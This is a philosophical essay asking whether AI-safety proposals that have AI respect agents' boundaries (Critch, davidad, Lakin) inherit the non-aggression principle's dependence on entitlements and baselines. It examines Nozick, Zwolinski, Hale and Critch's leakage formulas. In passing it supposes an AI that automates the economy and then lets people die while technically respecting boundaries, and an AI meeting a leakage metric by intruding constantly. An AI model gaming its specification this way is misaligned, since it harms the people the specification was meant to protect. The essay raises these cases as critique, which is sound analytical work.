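# Do proposals that AI respect agents' boundaries inherit the baseline problem of non-aggression?

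## What do boundary proposals ask of an AI, and what is the worry about them?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, or at least do nothing that people would consider a disaster. One approach is to teach a system human values in full, which is hard because people disagree about values and nobody has managed to write them down. Since 2022, a small group of AI safety researchers has explored a narrower approach based on the layers that separate a living thing's inside from its outside, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. They call such a layer a boundary or a membrane, using the words interchangeably. An AI that could recognise boundaries and leave them intact might be safe to live with even if it understood little of what people care about.

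Boundary proposals resemble an older rule in political philosophy, the non-aggression principle, which many libertarians hold and which forbids anyone to initiate force against other people or their property. Critics object that the principle has little content until someone settles who is entitled to what and which state of affairs counts as undisturbed. If boundary proposals need the same two questions settled, they require more of an AI than they appear to, because it would have to learn a good deal of ethics or law before it could tell a violation from an ordinary event.

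### Cells, skin and fences

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in a series of posts that began in July 2022. By a boundary he means "the approximate causal separation of regions", in physical space or an abstract space such as a computer network. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Chris Lakin, 2023) collects his examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border.

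The separation is only approximate. Skin lets heat through, ears let in speech, and a person with no exchange across the boundary would soon die. The layer counts as a boundary because inside and outside affect each other mainly through it. Critch later formalized this idea using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside.

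The list is odd, though, because it mixes bodies with property and territory. Membranes and skin are parts of bodies, and an organism that loses them dies whatever the law says. A fence is also physical, but its position depends on who owns the yard. If a family builds it a metre too far east, the boundary that matters to the neighbours is still the property line. A national border may have no physical barrier at all. Critch warns that he does not just mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm", which is easy to accept for a cell but needs an argument for yards and states.

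### A smaller target than human values

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* gave boundaries a definite role in a plan for AI safety. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed the plan in December 2022 and later led Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. In his plan, people and AI assistants build a formal model of the world, and people state what they want in the model's language. Before anything runs, software must establish that a proposed course of action stays within stated limits with high probability. The software needs a precise statement to check, and "the AI is safe" is too vague.

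The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is davidad's conjecture that a suitable statement exists ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). According to the hypothesis, there are features of finite world histories, as described in the model, that humans can understand and that each get a score of zero or below. If all the scores stay near zero, humanity very probably avoids extinction and comparable disasters. Holding them at zero is also feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science. A set of features can therefore fail to support the hypothesis either because its scores are impossible to keep at zero or because keeping them there guarantees little safety.

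Davidad was hopeful because of work by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant on boundaries. He expected to find some property, which he called Q, that fits into this chain:

all principles that humanity's idealised values would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Each arrow runs from a more demanding condition to a less demanding one. So Q has to rule out much more than mass killing, but it does not need to mention friendship or justice. Davidad compares this to hearing, where nobody needs a theory of music to know that sound under 80 decibels is safe for the ear.

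A short specification is appealing because humans can read and check it. Davidad compared it to law, in which people have drawn increasingly formal bright lines over the centuries around things that are definitely bad, without first agreeing on what is good. In January 2023 he wrote that his favourite target for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He thought it far less ambitious than "human values", and less unnatural than corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off.

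A small target also leaves some harms unaddressed. According to one explanation of the plan that Lakin reproduces, a boundary-preserving AI could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably couldn't be used against cancer, since a tumour grows inside the boundary. Davidad has since marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated by his thesis for Safeguarded AI, but it remains a good guide to what he wanted boundaries for.

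Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* distinguishes safety from full alignment and claims to address only safety. A bacterium survives only if its membrane does, a nation stays sovereign only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. An agent's safety may therefore consist largely in having its membrane preserved. Lakin likes that this account doesn't depend on preferences, since one can leave a bacterium's membrane alone without any view about what the bacterium wants. An intact membrane does not guarantee a good life, and Lakin calls the goal "bare minimum safety". He doubts that membranes capture even the whole of safety. But he also suggests, in a single sentence, that one might formalise and enforce "the boundaries of physical property rights" in a similar way, which would extend the approach to property.

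In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written exchange from February 2024, Lakin and davidad agreed on the outline of a proposal, which is to locate the important boundaries in the world, protect them, and separately specify a few goods such as clean air and water. Davidad aimed to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, on shutting humans out of cooperation. A commenter replied that the boundaries of property and of communities depend on culture, local law and custom, and "vary wildly". The commenter meant this as friendly advice, on the grounds that an AI could simply enforce whatever boundaries the law already protects, but conceded in effect that somebody has to choose the boundary in these cases.

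"Protect" can mean two things. An AI may *respect* boundaries by keeping its own acts within limits, or *defend* them by stopping violations by others. Davidad has described a defender of the second sort, a "night watchman" AI, more powerful than any rival, that keeps its citizens secure and does no more than that. Give each citizen *i* a score *b*ᵢ for violations of that citizen's boundaries and a score *r*ᵢ for any shortfall from a baseline of access to natural resources, both zero at best and negative otherwise. The night watchman maximises

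*U* = minᵢ min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

Because *U* is a minimum, the worst-treated citizen fixes it. The AI cannot make up for violating one person by benefiting a million others.

### Whose is it, and compared with what?

This refusal to trade one person off against others has a well-known precedent in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that rights, in his theory, are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a very good result. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2022) uses the same image as the AI researchers, describing one person's rights as "the boundary conditions" on another's actions. It adds that these conditions are moral, not physical, since Jones is able to murder Smith but ought not to. Critch's boundaries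 start instead from causal separations that can be measured, and the hope is that these will serve much of the purpose that rights serve in Nozick's theory.

Nozick also had an entitlement theory, an account of who has a rightful claim to which body, thing, space or service. His theory was historical, meaning that a person is entitled to a holding if it came to them in the right way, whatever the overall distribution. A baseline, by contrast, is the state of affairs with which one compares an outcome to decide whether somebody was harmed, coerced or intruded upon.

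Suppose that Ruth and Omar both claim a field. Ruth has a deed from her grandmother. Omar has grazed sheep there for twenty years and says that the deed describes a different plot. One morning he finds Ruth planting beans, takes her by the arm and walks her out through the gate. If the field is Ruth's, he has forced her off her own land. If it is Omar's, she was trespassing and he used mild force to end it, which the non-aggression principle allows. The physical events are the same in both cases, so whether Omar violated the principle depends on who owns the field. This is the entitlement question.

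Suppose now that a court awards the field to Omar. For years he has let Ruth draw water from the well there, and this summer he padlocks the gate. Whether he has done something to her or only stopped doing something for her depends on what her situation is compared with. On a status-quo baseline, the comparison is with last summer, and she is worse off. On a normality baseline, it is with what neighbours in the valley normally allow one another, and she may not be worse off. On an inaction baseline, it is with what would have happened had Omar done nothing. The gate would have stayed open, so she is again worse off. But if his favour had been to carry the water to her door, and he now stays at home, then on the inaction baseline he has done nothing to her.

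A libertarian may say that the court has settled this too, because the well is Omar's and so Ruth has lost nothing that was hers. This is a good answer for someone who already has a theory of rights, because it measures Ruth's loss against her rights. An AI whose designers hoped to leave such theories out needs a different point of comparison. Fixing the baseline first, without settling who is entitled to what, doesn't help either. An AI that preserves things as they stood when it was switched on will favor whoever happened to be in the field at the time.

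An AI that only respects boundaries might be able to stay out of the quarrel, at least until Omar asks it to plough the field, but an AI acting as a night watchman cannot. If it draws one boundary around the field for Ruth and another for Omar, then whichever of them has the use of the field, the other's score is below zero, and so is *U*.

The same difficulty comes up between states. Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a superhuman AI that would keep the peace, chiefly by preventing invasions and large-scale catastrophes. He asks what it should do about Chinese military action in Taiwan, and allows that the major powers might have to include an exception to get China's agreement. Whether such an action is an invasion depends on whose territory Taiwan is. Neyman would have the powers negotiate cases like this before they build the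 system, which is sensible, but it means that the AI would get the disputed boundary from a negotiated agreement rather than from facts about the world.

The clearest example of the baseline problem comes from a commenter on Lakin's compilation, who described an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. People die, even though the AI has "respected" every boundary. Lakin answered that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be theft. That may be right, but theft requires that the victims had a claim to what was taken, so the answer relies on an entitlement to fill a gap in the baseline. It also doesn't apply if the AI promised nothing.

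The 2022 draft and its comments contain two baselines. Davidad wanted Q to secure some minimum of good things, for instance enough resources for everyone's "previous standard of living", which is a status-quo baseline. In a footnote, only the counterfactual impact of the AI's own actions would count towards the scores during an initial period of building, so the baseline is what would have happened otherwise. The two can give different results, for example when a family whose farm was about to fail anyway falls below its previous standard of living without the AI having made any difference to it.

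### The debt to Nozick

Boundary researchers have heard from a sympathetic philosopher that their proposals resemble libertarianism. In a 2023 draft of *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), William D'Alessandro argued that an AI that faithfully followed standard duty-based ethics could still endanger humanity. In the discussion of the draft, Lakin suggested that a rule of respecting the boundaries of sovereign agents might escape the objections. D'Alessandro replied that this sort of view has much in common with the libertarian tradition in duty-based ethics, that philosophers had been arguing over it at least since Nozick in the 1970s, and that enthusiasts should read them before reinventing everything. He also invited Critch and davidad to say more about their versions. In the draft, he had written that the libertarian option might avoid some of the problems he raised for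 other theories, but he doubted that it offered a simple route to safety.

Another reply in the thread acknowledged that its writer's use of "night watchman" certainly derives from Nozick, who popularised the term for a state that does little more than protect people against violence and theft. The writer is presumably davidad, since the phrase is his in this discussion.

Common ancestry does not show that boundary proposals inherited the baseline problem along with the phrase. Nozick needed an entitlement theory because his boundaries were moral from the start. Lakin was optimistic, in the same thread, because anyone can observe a membrane. If so, an AI could see where the limits lie without first deciding who deserves what. That is plausible for a bacterium, but an observer of the disputed field who sees Ruth, Omar, a gate and some beans would still have to ask about the deed.

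## Why does a ban on aggression need a theory of entitlement and a baseline?

Libertarians have long disagreed about how far the act itself determines whether something is aggression. Murray Rothbard, an economist who based his political theory on the non-aggression principle, defined aggression as "the initiation of the use or threat of physical violence" against anyone's person or property. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks the problem starts with the word "property". In *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016), he argues that many libertarians use a moralised definition of aggression, one that already relies on the idea of a right. He thinks their principle is really about protecting property rights, and that talk of aggression adds little to it.

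### Who is the aggressor in the field?

Zwolinski's best-known example comes from a short 2013 article, which George H. Smith quotes and responds to in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*. B hides in the bushes beside an empty field, and when A walks across it, B springs out and hits A over the head with a club. B looks like the aggressor, but if B owns the field and A had no permission to cross it, on the libertarian view A was aggressing against B.

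If aggression means physical force, only B commits it, since A has touched nobody. The result doesn't depend on the club. An owner who takes a peaceful trespasser by the arm and walks her to the gate is also the first to use force, and so is a police officer who does it for him. According to a note in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, common-law battery also covers unwanted contact with things closely associated with a person's body, such as a hat or a purse, but it would be hard to extend that idea to forty acres of grass. A libertarian who kept to this definition of aggression would have to give up most of what owners now do about trespassers and squatters.

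Suppose instead that aggression means violating rights. Then, as with Ruth and Omar, who counts as the aggressor depends on who owns the field. This definition fits what libertarians want to say about trespass, but it also lets people with opposite politics accept the same principle. Someone who believes that land belongs to everyone in common can say that B aggressed when he put up the fence, and that pulling it down is self-defence. This person and Rothbard both forbid aggression, but they would have the police stop different people. They disagree about property, and the ban on aggression can't settle that disagreement because each of them has to decide who owns the land before applying the ban.

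Rothbard made the order of reasoning plain in discussing lifeboat cases, in which philosophers ask who may stay aboard when there isn't room for everyone. He wrote that the vital question is "who owns the lifeboat?"

Zwolinski concludes only that owners can't justify using force against trespassers by saying "we are not the aggressors", because that isn't true unless their property claim is already valid. Owners may still have excellent reasons for using force, such as the benefits of secure property.

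Smith replies that Rothbard never denied that non-aggression depends on a theory of property. Rothbard put property into the definition, equated aggression with invasion, and explained at length how people come to own things, so Zwolinski's criticism restates a point that Rothbard insisted on. This is mostly fair as a defence of Rothbard, although Zwolinski notes that Rothbard sometimes called non-aggression the one central axiom and at other times derived it, along with his rules for acquiring property, from self-ownership. But Smith thereby concedes that the principle cannot stand alone. Rothbard could build property into the definition because he had a theory of property. Someone who hopes that a ban on crossing boundaries will spare an AI from learning such a theory cannot give Smith's answer.

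### Freedom defined by rights

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist critic of Nozick, had earlier made a similar complaint about freedom. Nozick defended private property partly by arguing that redistribution interferes with people's liberty. Cohen replied that property interferes with liberty too. In a passage reproduced in *Cohen on Money* (2006), he argues that a distribution of property is a distribution of "rights of interference". If A owns a thing and B does not, A can use it undisturbed, but somebody will normally stop B if he tries. For example, if a woman cannot afford the train to Glasgow, staff will keep her off it. Money would have removed that obstacle, so Cohen concludes that her poverty makes her less free, even if freedom means only the absence of interference.

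Nozick could answer that nobody restricts the woman's freedom, because she has no right to board. But then freedom means not having one's rights violated. In Nozick's theory, justice also consists in nobody's rights being violated, so he can no longer appeal to freedom to show that his list of rights is the just one. Cohen called this reasoning circular, and some libertarians agree. *Against Moralized Freedom*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, observes that private ownership appeals to people because they would hate to ask a central planner's permission to paint a bedroom wall. That is an appeal to plain non-interference. If liberty means only the freedom to do what one has a right to do, the essay argues, then it is circular to defend property rights because they protect liberty.

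Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, imagines a single owner acquiring whole cities through legitimate sales. The owner tells residents where to work, how to dress and what they may read. Rothbard defines freedom as a condition in which nobody invades anyone's body or legitimate property, so by his definition these residents are free. Zwolinski objects that the definition doesn't distinguish such cities from a free society, though he doesn't predict that libertarian institutions would produce them.

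Cohen questions the assumption that the world's resources start out unowned. They might belong to everyone jointly, in which case the first person to fence a field took something from the rest. In *Analytical Marxism versus Libertarian Rights*, the libertarian philosopher David Gordon denies that libertarians beg the question by assuming that no such collective rights exist. Perhaps he is right, and those who claim the whole earth for everybody should have to prove it. But a dispute over who first owned the land, and who has to prove it, is a dispute about entitlement. Winning it would give libertarians a theory of property to support the ban, which Zwolinski said the ban required.

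### The slave owner's proposal

The need for a baseline is separate, and Nozick gave the standard example of it in his 1969 essay "Coercion". Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article, also called *Coercion*, treats that essay as the source of most later discussion. In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he tells the slave that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some service.

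Most theorists have held that threats coerce and offers don't. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. "Worse off" and "better off" are relative to a baseline, and Nozick considered two baselines, the course of events one would normally expect and the course morality requires.

| Compared with | If the slave refuses | If he performs the service | The proposal is |
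|---|---|---|---|
| The usual course: a beating every morning | He is no worse off | He is better off, if the service is less bad than a beating | An offer |
| The required course: no beating, and no slavery | He is worse off by a beating | He is worse off by the service | A threat |

The usual course of events is a normality baseline, and it gives a result that few people can accept. Because the owner has been cruel for years, one morning without cruelty counts as a favour. An inaction baseline is no more reliable here, because "the owner does nothing" can mean two things. If he had merely kept quiet, the beating would have followed as usual, but if he had stayed in bed, there would have been no beating.

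Nozick's own solution was to use whichever course the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. That is the right result for the slave, but the rule gives the wrong result in other cases. In the well example, Omar has let Ruth draw water from his well for years and now tells her that she may continue only if she mends his wall. Ruth prefers the usual course, in which the water is free, so on Nozick's rule Omar has threatened her, even if he never owed her any water. Kiener reports that Daniel Lyons objected to giving the recipient's preferences this role. The rule also still depends on morality, because the slave can choose the required course as his baseline only after somebody has worked out what morality requires.

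Alan Wertheimer, who developed one of the best-known moralised accounts of coercion, allowed that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. This is useful to a judge who knows whether the case concerns a contract or a crime, but less useful to someone writing a general rule in advance.

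The principle forbids the beating because it is physical violence, and a libertarian might say that no one needs a baseline to see this. That is correct, provided that the rule treats the slave's body as his own and not as the owner's property, but it doesn't settle what to do about the proposal. Suppose that a guardian can block the bargain but can't stop the beatings. If the proposal is a wrong, blocking it seems to protect the slave, yet it leaves him with a beating that he would have accepted the bargain to avoid. The libertarian's point also depends on the harm being violent. If the owner withheld breakfast every day instead, a ban on violence couldn't be applied until someone decided whether he owed the slave breakfast.

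Some philosophers have tried to define coercion without moral premises. David Zimmerman identifies threats by comparing a proposal with the usual course of events, but he adds that an offer can also coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation. The slave owner does this by keeping the man enslaved, so Zimmerman can count the owner's proposal as coercive without first saying what the owner owes him.

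A non-moralised definition of coercion causes difficulty when someone wants to forbid everything it covers. Defenders of such definitions accept that a robber who demands money at gunpoint and a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" are both coercing. This is sensible as a description, but a rule against coercion so defined would forbid both threats, and anyone who wants to exempt the officer has to explain why his threat is justified. Zimmerman's clause about preventing a better situation raises the same worry, since it seems to cover a landowner who keeps people off his fields and then offers them badly paid work there.

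### Property law as a baseline

Robert Hale, an American legal scholar, had made that last point about property in general half a century earlier. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) pointed out that the law forbids a non-owner to handle the owner's goods even peacefully, so a government that protects property also forces peaceful people to leave those goods alone. He was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wrongly held that the government merely stops non-owners from using force against owners.

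The owner can choose whether to lift this prohibition, and can therefore charge for lifting it. In one of Hale's examples, a customer pays five cents for legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts. In another, a worker has no property, and the law forbids him to eat any food without its owner's consent. He can't grow his own because all the land belongs to other people, and he can't make anything to sell without using their equipment. So he takes a job, and Hale says that the law of property has coerced him into it. Hale adds that workers exert pressure in return by threatening to withhold their labour, and that this largely accounts for their wages above bare subsistence.

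Hale was not condemning wages. He thought people deny that many innocent acts are coercive because they hear "coercion" as an accusation. His more lasting contribution was to show how existing duties determine which acts people condemn as coercive. A motorist might tell a pedestrian, "Pay me a thousand dollars and I'll take care to steer round you; otherwise I'll do nothing." In form this is a promise to help for a fee, but everyone hears it as a threat because drivers already have a duty to steer round pedestrians.

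Hale thought that defining coercion as demanding something in return for not breaking a duty was useless for judging a legal system. If the duty is legal, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, including one that allows slavery. Where the law permits owners to beat slaves, Nozick's slave owner demands something in return for not doing what he is legally free to do, so under this definition he coerces no one. If the duty is moral, calling the owner's pressure coercive just restates the conclusion that it is unjustified, and can't also be the reason for that conclusion. Hale therefore preferred a meaning of "coercion" that involved no moral judgement.

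As a result, Hale found coercion nearly everywhere. He thought that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would change who exerts government-backed constraint, but not how much of it there is. Zwolinski objects, in *Are markets coercive?* (2026), that the same reasoning covers rights over one's own body. A person who refuses to give up a kidney also excludes others from something they need, and the law backs the refusal with force. If this is coercion in the same sense as forced labour, the word no longer helps anyone tell good arrangements from bad ones. The objection is sound against people who quote Hale to condemn markets. But it does not refute his point about the motorist, and it does not help defenders of non-aggression, since nobody could obey a ban on everything that Hale calls coercion.

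### Can the principle supply what it lacks?

Defenders of the non-aggression principle differ in how much of this criticism they concede. Writing for the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, Gordon grants Zwolinski's main point that the principle doesn't specify what property rights people have. But he disputes the writer Julian Sanchez's harsher charge that the principle is a tautology. Sanchez argued that if a right is by definition an enforceable claim, "don't aggress" amounts to "enforce only the rights that people really have", and the whole difficulty is finding out which rights those are.

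Gordon has a good answer to this. Some moral theories would permit force for reasons unrelated to anyone's claims. A utilitarian might take money from billionaires because the poor would get more happiness out of it, without supposing that the poor have a *right* to the money. Or someone might accept that billionaires have property rights but hold that a large enough gain in welfare overrides them. The non-aggression principle rules out both, since it permits force only in response to a violation of rights. So the principle has content, and like davidad's night watchman, it doesn't allow trading one person off against others. But this content concerns what one may do about boundaries once one knows where they are. In the field example, Gordon's version of the principle forbids B to club A merely to make a crowd of onlookers happy, but it doesn't determine who owns the grass.

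Gordon also thinks that critics demand too much precision. He says that the point at which drifting smoke becomes a harm is partly a matter of convention, and that a concept with vague edges can still have clear cases. He is right about that. The economist David Friedman goes further and treats property itself as a kind of convention. But Ruth and Omar each claim the whole field, so their quarrel is not about a vague edge.

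In *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, J. C. Lester tries to do without a prior theory of property. He defines aggression as proactively interfering with other people and derives property from its absence. If I make a spear, a hut or a rabbit stew without making you worse off, I have not interfered with you, but you would interfere with me by taking it, so it is mine. Where interference is unavoidable, as when I need a fire and you would suffer from the smoke, the aim is to minimise it. Lester therefore rejects the choice between defining aggression as physical force and defining it as the violation of rights, and his account explains why property in a stew might arise without a legislature or a deed.

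It needs a baseline, though, and Lester puts one into the phrase "you are not worse off as a result". The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, which may be unclear. If I had not snared the rabbit, you might have snared it an hour later, or it might have got away. Land makes this harder, because fencing a field always deprives other people of the chance to walk across it. Lester allows for such remaining losses and would minimise them too, but this requires a way to measure them. For imposed risks, he suggests roughly the sum the victim would require to accept the risk. But asking only what the victim of smoke would accept assumes that the victim starts with a right to clean air. It would be fairer to compare the sum one neighbour would need to put up with smoke with the sum the other would need to go without a fire. Even then, a rich neighbour will usually demand more than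 a poor one, so the existing distribution of property would influence the result.

In reply to Zwolinski's example, Lester argues that clubbing a trespasser is disproportionate and therefore a new act of aggression. Most people will agree, but proportion doesn't settle whether putting a firm hand on the trespasser's arm would be aggression.

Unlike Lester, the philosopher Billy Christmas accepts that non-aggression depends on a theory of property. In 2018 he proposed that both rest on a single deeper commitment to non-interference. This would answer the complaint that libertarians add property as an unexplained extra. Whether it also decides cases depends on what counts as interference, since on Cohen's view every distribution of property permits some interference.

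One could develop the idea by distinguishing interrupting what somebody is doing from frustrating what they would like to do. If A walks across an empty field that B isn't using, she interrupts nothing, and B interferes with her if he stops her, even if he owns the field. If she tramples the beans he is planting, she interferes with him. This distinction settles Zwolinski's example without first deciding who owns the field. But it makes property much weaker than most libertarians want, since owners would lose the power to keep people off land they leave idle. It also doesn't settle the quarrel between Ruth and Omar, because her beans and his sheep can't share the plot, so each of them interrupts the other. Saying that the earlier user wins requires a rule for deciding whether Omar's twenty years of grazing count for more than whatever Ruth's grandmother did there before him, and such a rule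 is itself a small theory of entitlement.

Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, instead defends the full theory of property. In *Contra Matt Zwolinski on Murray Rothbard on Ownership and Property*, Block (2025) begins from Rothbard's argument that there are only three possibilities: each person owns himself, everyone owns an equal share of everyone, or some people own the others. Equal shares would be fatal, since nobody could lift an arm to eat without the consent of a majority of eight billion co-owners. Nobody can justify letting one group own the rest. That leaves self-ownership. People then acquire land by being the first to work on it, and pass it on by gift or sale.

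Zwolinski replies that the list leaves out most of what people believe, for example that we own ourselves but must help in a dire emergency, or that we may sell our labour but not our kidneys. Block compares this objection to rejecting the distinction between left-handed and right-handed people because some are ambidextrous. Zwolinski shows why the comparison fails by putting it into the form of Rothbard's argument: everyone is left-handed or right-handed, being left-handed is unacceptable, so everyone must be right-handed. An argument by elimination fails if it leaves out intermediate cases, even if the classification it uses is still sound. Block has a better point about emergencies. Somebody in the world is always in desperate need, so a duty to help could take up a person's whole life. Zwolinski answers that most theories limit the duty by distance, burden and ability to help. That is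 true, but it commits him to saying where the limits lie.

Zwolinski and Block's exchange about a stolen purse matters more for boundaries. Zwolinski said that a thief controls the purse but doesn't own it. Block replies that the thief does own it *de facto*, because he can use it and keep others away, while the victim remains the owner *de jure*, or by right. Zwolinski takes this as a concession, and it is hard to see it otherwise. Anyone watching can see who controls the purse, but the non-aggression principle protects the person who has a right to it. Even if all of Block's arguments succeeded, he would have supplied the entitlement theory the principle needs, not shown that it can do without one.

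The defenders also depart from their simple principle when they discuss omissions. Zwolinski asked whether parents may let a three-year-old starve, so long as they use no force. Gordon answers that starving someone who cannot leave is murder. Lester answers that a parent has taken on a duty of care, as a lifeguard does when a child enters the pool relying on him. Both reach the right verdict, but Lester does so by adding a duty, and Gordon relies on an ordinary idea of murder that treats food as part of the normal or required course of events. The same question would arise if an AI locked a person in a room and stopped bringing meals.

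### A test in two parts

We can therefore ask two questions about any rule that forbids crossing a person's boundary. Can we apply it to the field, and say whether A or B crossed the boundary, without assuming who owns the field? And can we apply it to the slave, and say whether the owner's proposal makes the slave better or worse off, without assuming what the owner owes him?

A rule can do without a theory of entitlement only if its supporters accept the verdicts it gives without one. A ban on unwanted touching can be applied without deciding who owns a field, but its supporters must then accept that an owner who leads a trespasser out by the arm does wrong. A rule that measures harm against the usual course of events can be applied without deciding what a slave owner owes his slave. But if the owner usually beats the slave every morning, the rule's supporters must accept that he benefits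 the slave by selling him a morning without a beating.

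## Can a boundary be found in the world without deciding who is entitled to what?

Boundary researchers hope to measure where a boundary lies instead of deciding who owns what. A doctor can locate a person's skin without knowing that person's legal rights, and Critch has tried to define mathematically what an AI would measure to locate other boundaries in the same way.

### Four parts of the world

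Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, treats the world as a sequence of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before. He divides every state into four parts:

- the viscera, V, which are the inside of the system;
- the active boundary, A, which the inside mainly controls, and which one can think of as the system's actions;
- the passive boundary, P, which the outside mainly controls, and which one can think of as its perceptions;
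- the environment, E, which is everything else.

Critch defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its viscera from the environment. The boundary has active features that carry influence outward and passive features that carry it inward. The boundary and viscera must also carry out a decision-making process that maintains this structure. The viscera, boundary and environment need not occupy separate regions of space, but together they must cover the whole world without counting anything twice.

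To say how good the separation is, Critch uses mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Seeing how a fair coin landed removes one bit of uncertainty about that coin and none about a coin in the next room. Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), is how much Y would tell an observer about X if the observer already knew Z. Critch defines two kinds of leakage:

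Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Infiltration is leakage inward. Suppose an observer knows Ruth's entire internal state, what she is doing and what is reaching her senses. If facts about the rest of the world would still help him predict her next thought or movement, something is influencing her without coming through her senses, as radiation does when it passes through the skin. Exfiltration is leakage outward. It is above zero if Ruth's thoughts help predict what happens around her even when the observer already knows her actions, for instance because someone is reading her mind with a scanner. A perfect boundary would have zero infiltration and zero exfiltration, but no real boundary is perfect.

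Someone has to choose two parts of the formulas. One is φ, the reference distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole histories of the world. The other is Agg, a way of combining the leakage at different times, such as an average or a maximum. If a boundary leaks badly for one moment in a thousand and not at all otherwise, the average is a thousandth of the maximum, so an AI that uses only the average could overlook a brief catastrophe.

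The decision-making part of the definition uses a decision rule, a function that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. Because the rule doesn't take E as an input, it can predict the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch is asking how well the rule predicts the system's choices, whether or not those choices are good, so a rule can fit even a terrible chess player well. In his sense, the system survives as long as the rule continues to fit, and the system's own decisions must not end that fit. Stepping off a cliff would violate this condition, unlike eating lunch. Critch admits that the condition is somewhat circular, since the system perpetuates the sense in which it makes decisions, but mathematicians often define things by conditions that refer back to them, and the circularity seems harmless here.

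Critch also uses decision rules to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms, the paramecia Alex and Bailey, open up to exchange DNA. Material crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch counts no violation because Bailey's own decision rule kept operating and led Bailey to open. This is an appealing substitute for consent because nobody has to ask what Bailey is entitled to, but it is less convincing for people. Someone who opens her front door to a con artist is also following her own decision rule, since that rule only describes how she responds to what she perceives.

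### Are bits more objective than preferences?

Critch wants AI researchers to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), he argues that boundaries are more objective because different observers can often detect them "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables", whereas they have to infer preferences from behaviour. He applies this to confining an AI to a box. Critch would define the box by the flow of information, so that the limit doesn't depend on the AI's understanding of what anyone prefers. Some people had instead suggested that a well-aligned AI would stay in the box because people prefer it to. He also suspects that living systems with very different tastes tend to converge on respect for boundaries, because all of them can recognise one. He labels this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to be found.

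Preferences, like boundaries, are facts about the world. A program's source code might reveal its preferences, and people often say what they want. The difference is one of degree, since an agent's boundary is usually visible from outside and its preferences usually are not. This is a real advantage of using boundaries in the case of a bacterium, whose membrane can be seen under a microscope.

For people, the advantage is smaller than "counting bits" suggests. To calculate Ruth's infiltration, an observer has to hold her viscera fixed, including the state of her brain, which nobody can measure in nearly enough detail. An AI would have to estimate that state from her behavior, just as it would have to estimate her preferences.

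### One leak with several measurements

A bigger difficulty is that mutual information depends on probabilities, so it is not defined for a single event. For example, suppose a system has one internal bit and one perceived bit, P, and its environment is a single bit, E. P is stuck at 0. At each step, the internal bit copies E with probability 0.2, bypassing perception, and otherwise copies P. Nothing else varies.

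If E is 0, the next internal state is certain to be 0. If E is 1, the next internal state is 1 with probability 0.2. Writing q for the probability that φ gives to E being 1, the infiltration at each step is

Infil = h(0.2q) − q·h(0.2)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x. So h(0.2q) is the observer's uncertainty about the next internal state before looking at E, and q·h(0.2) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

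| How often E is 1 under φ | Uncertainty before seeing E | Uncertainty after seeing E | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.469 bits | 0.361 bits | 0.108 bits |
| 1% of the time | 0.021 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Always | 0.722 bits | 0.722 bits | 0 bits |

The mechanism is the same in every row, so an observer could not distinguish a system with 0.108 bits of infiltration from one with an eighth as much by examining the hole in the boundary. The bottom row is the most worrying. The outside gets in on a fifth of all steps there, more often than in the other rows, yet infiltration is zero because E never changes, so learning its value tells the observer nothing. By this measure, a factory that leaked the same dose of gas into a house every hour forever would not be infiltrating it.

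The reference distribution can therefore act as a hidden normality baseline, with the same fault as in the case of Nozick's slave, which is that whatever is certain under φ isn't counted. If φ tracks what actually happens, an AI told to keep infiltration low could comply by intruding very rarely or all the time.

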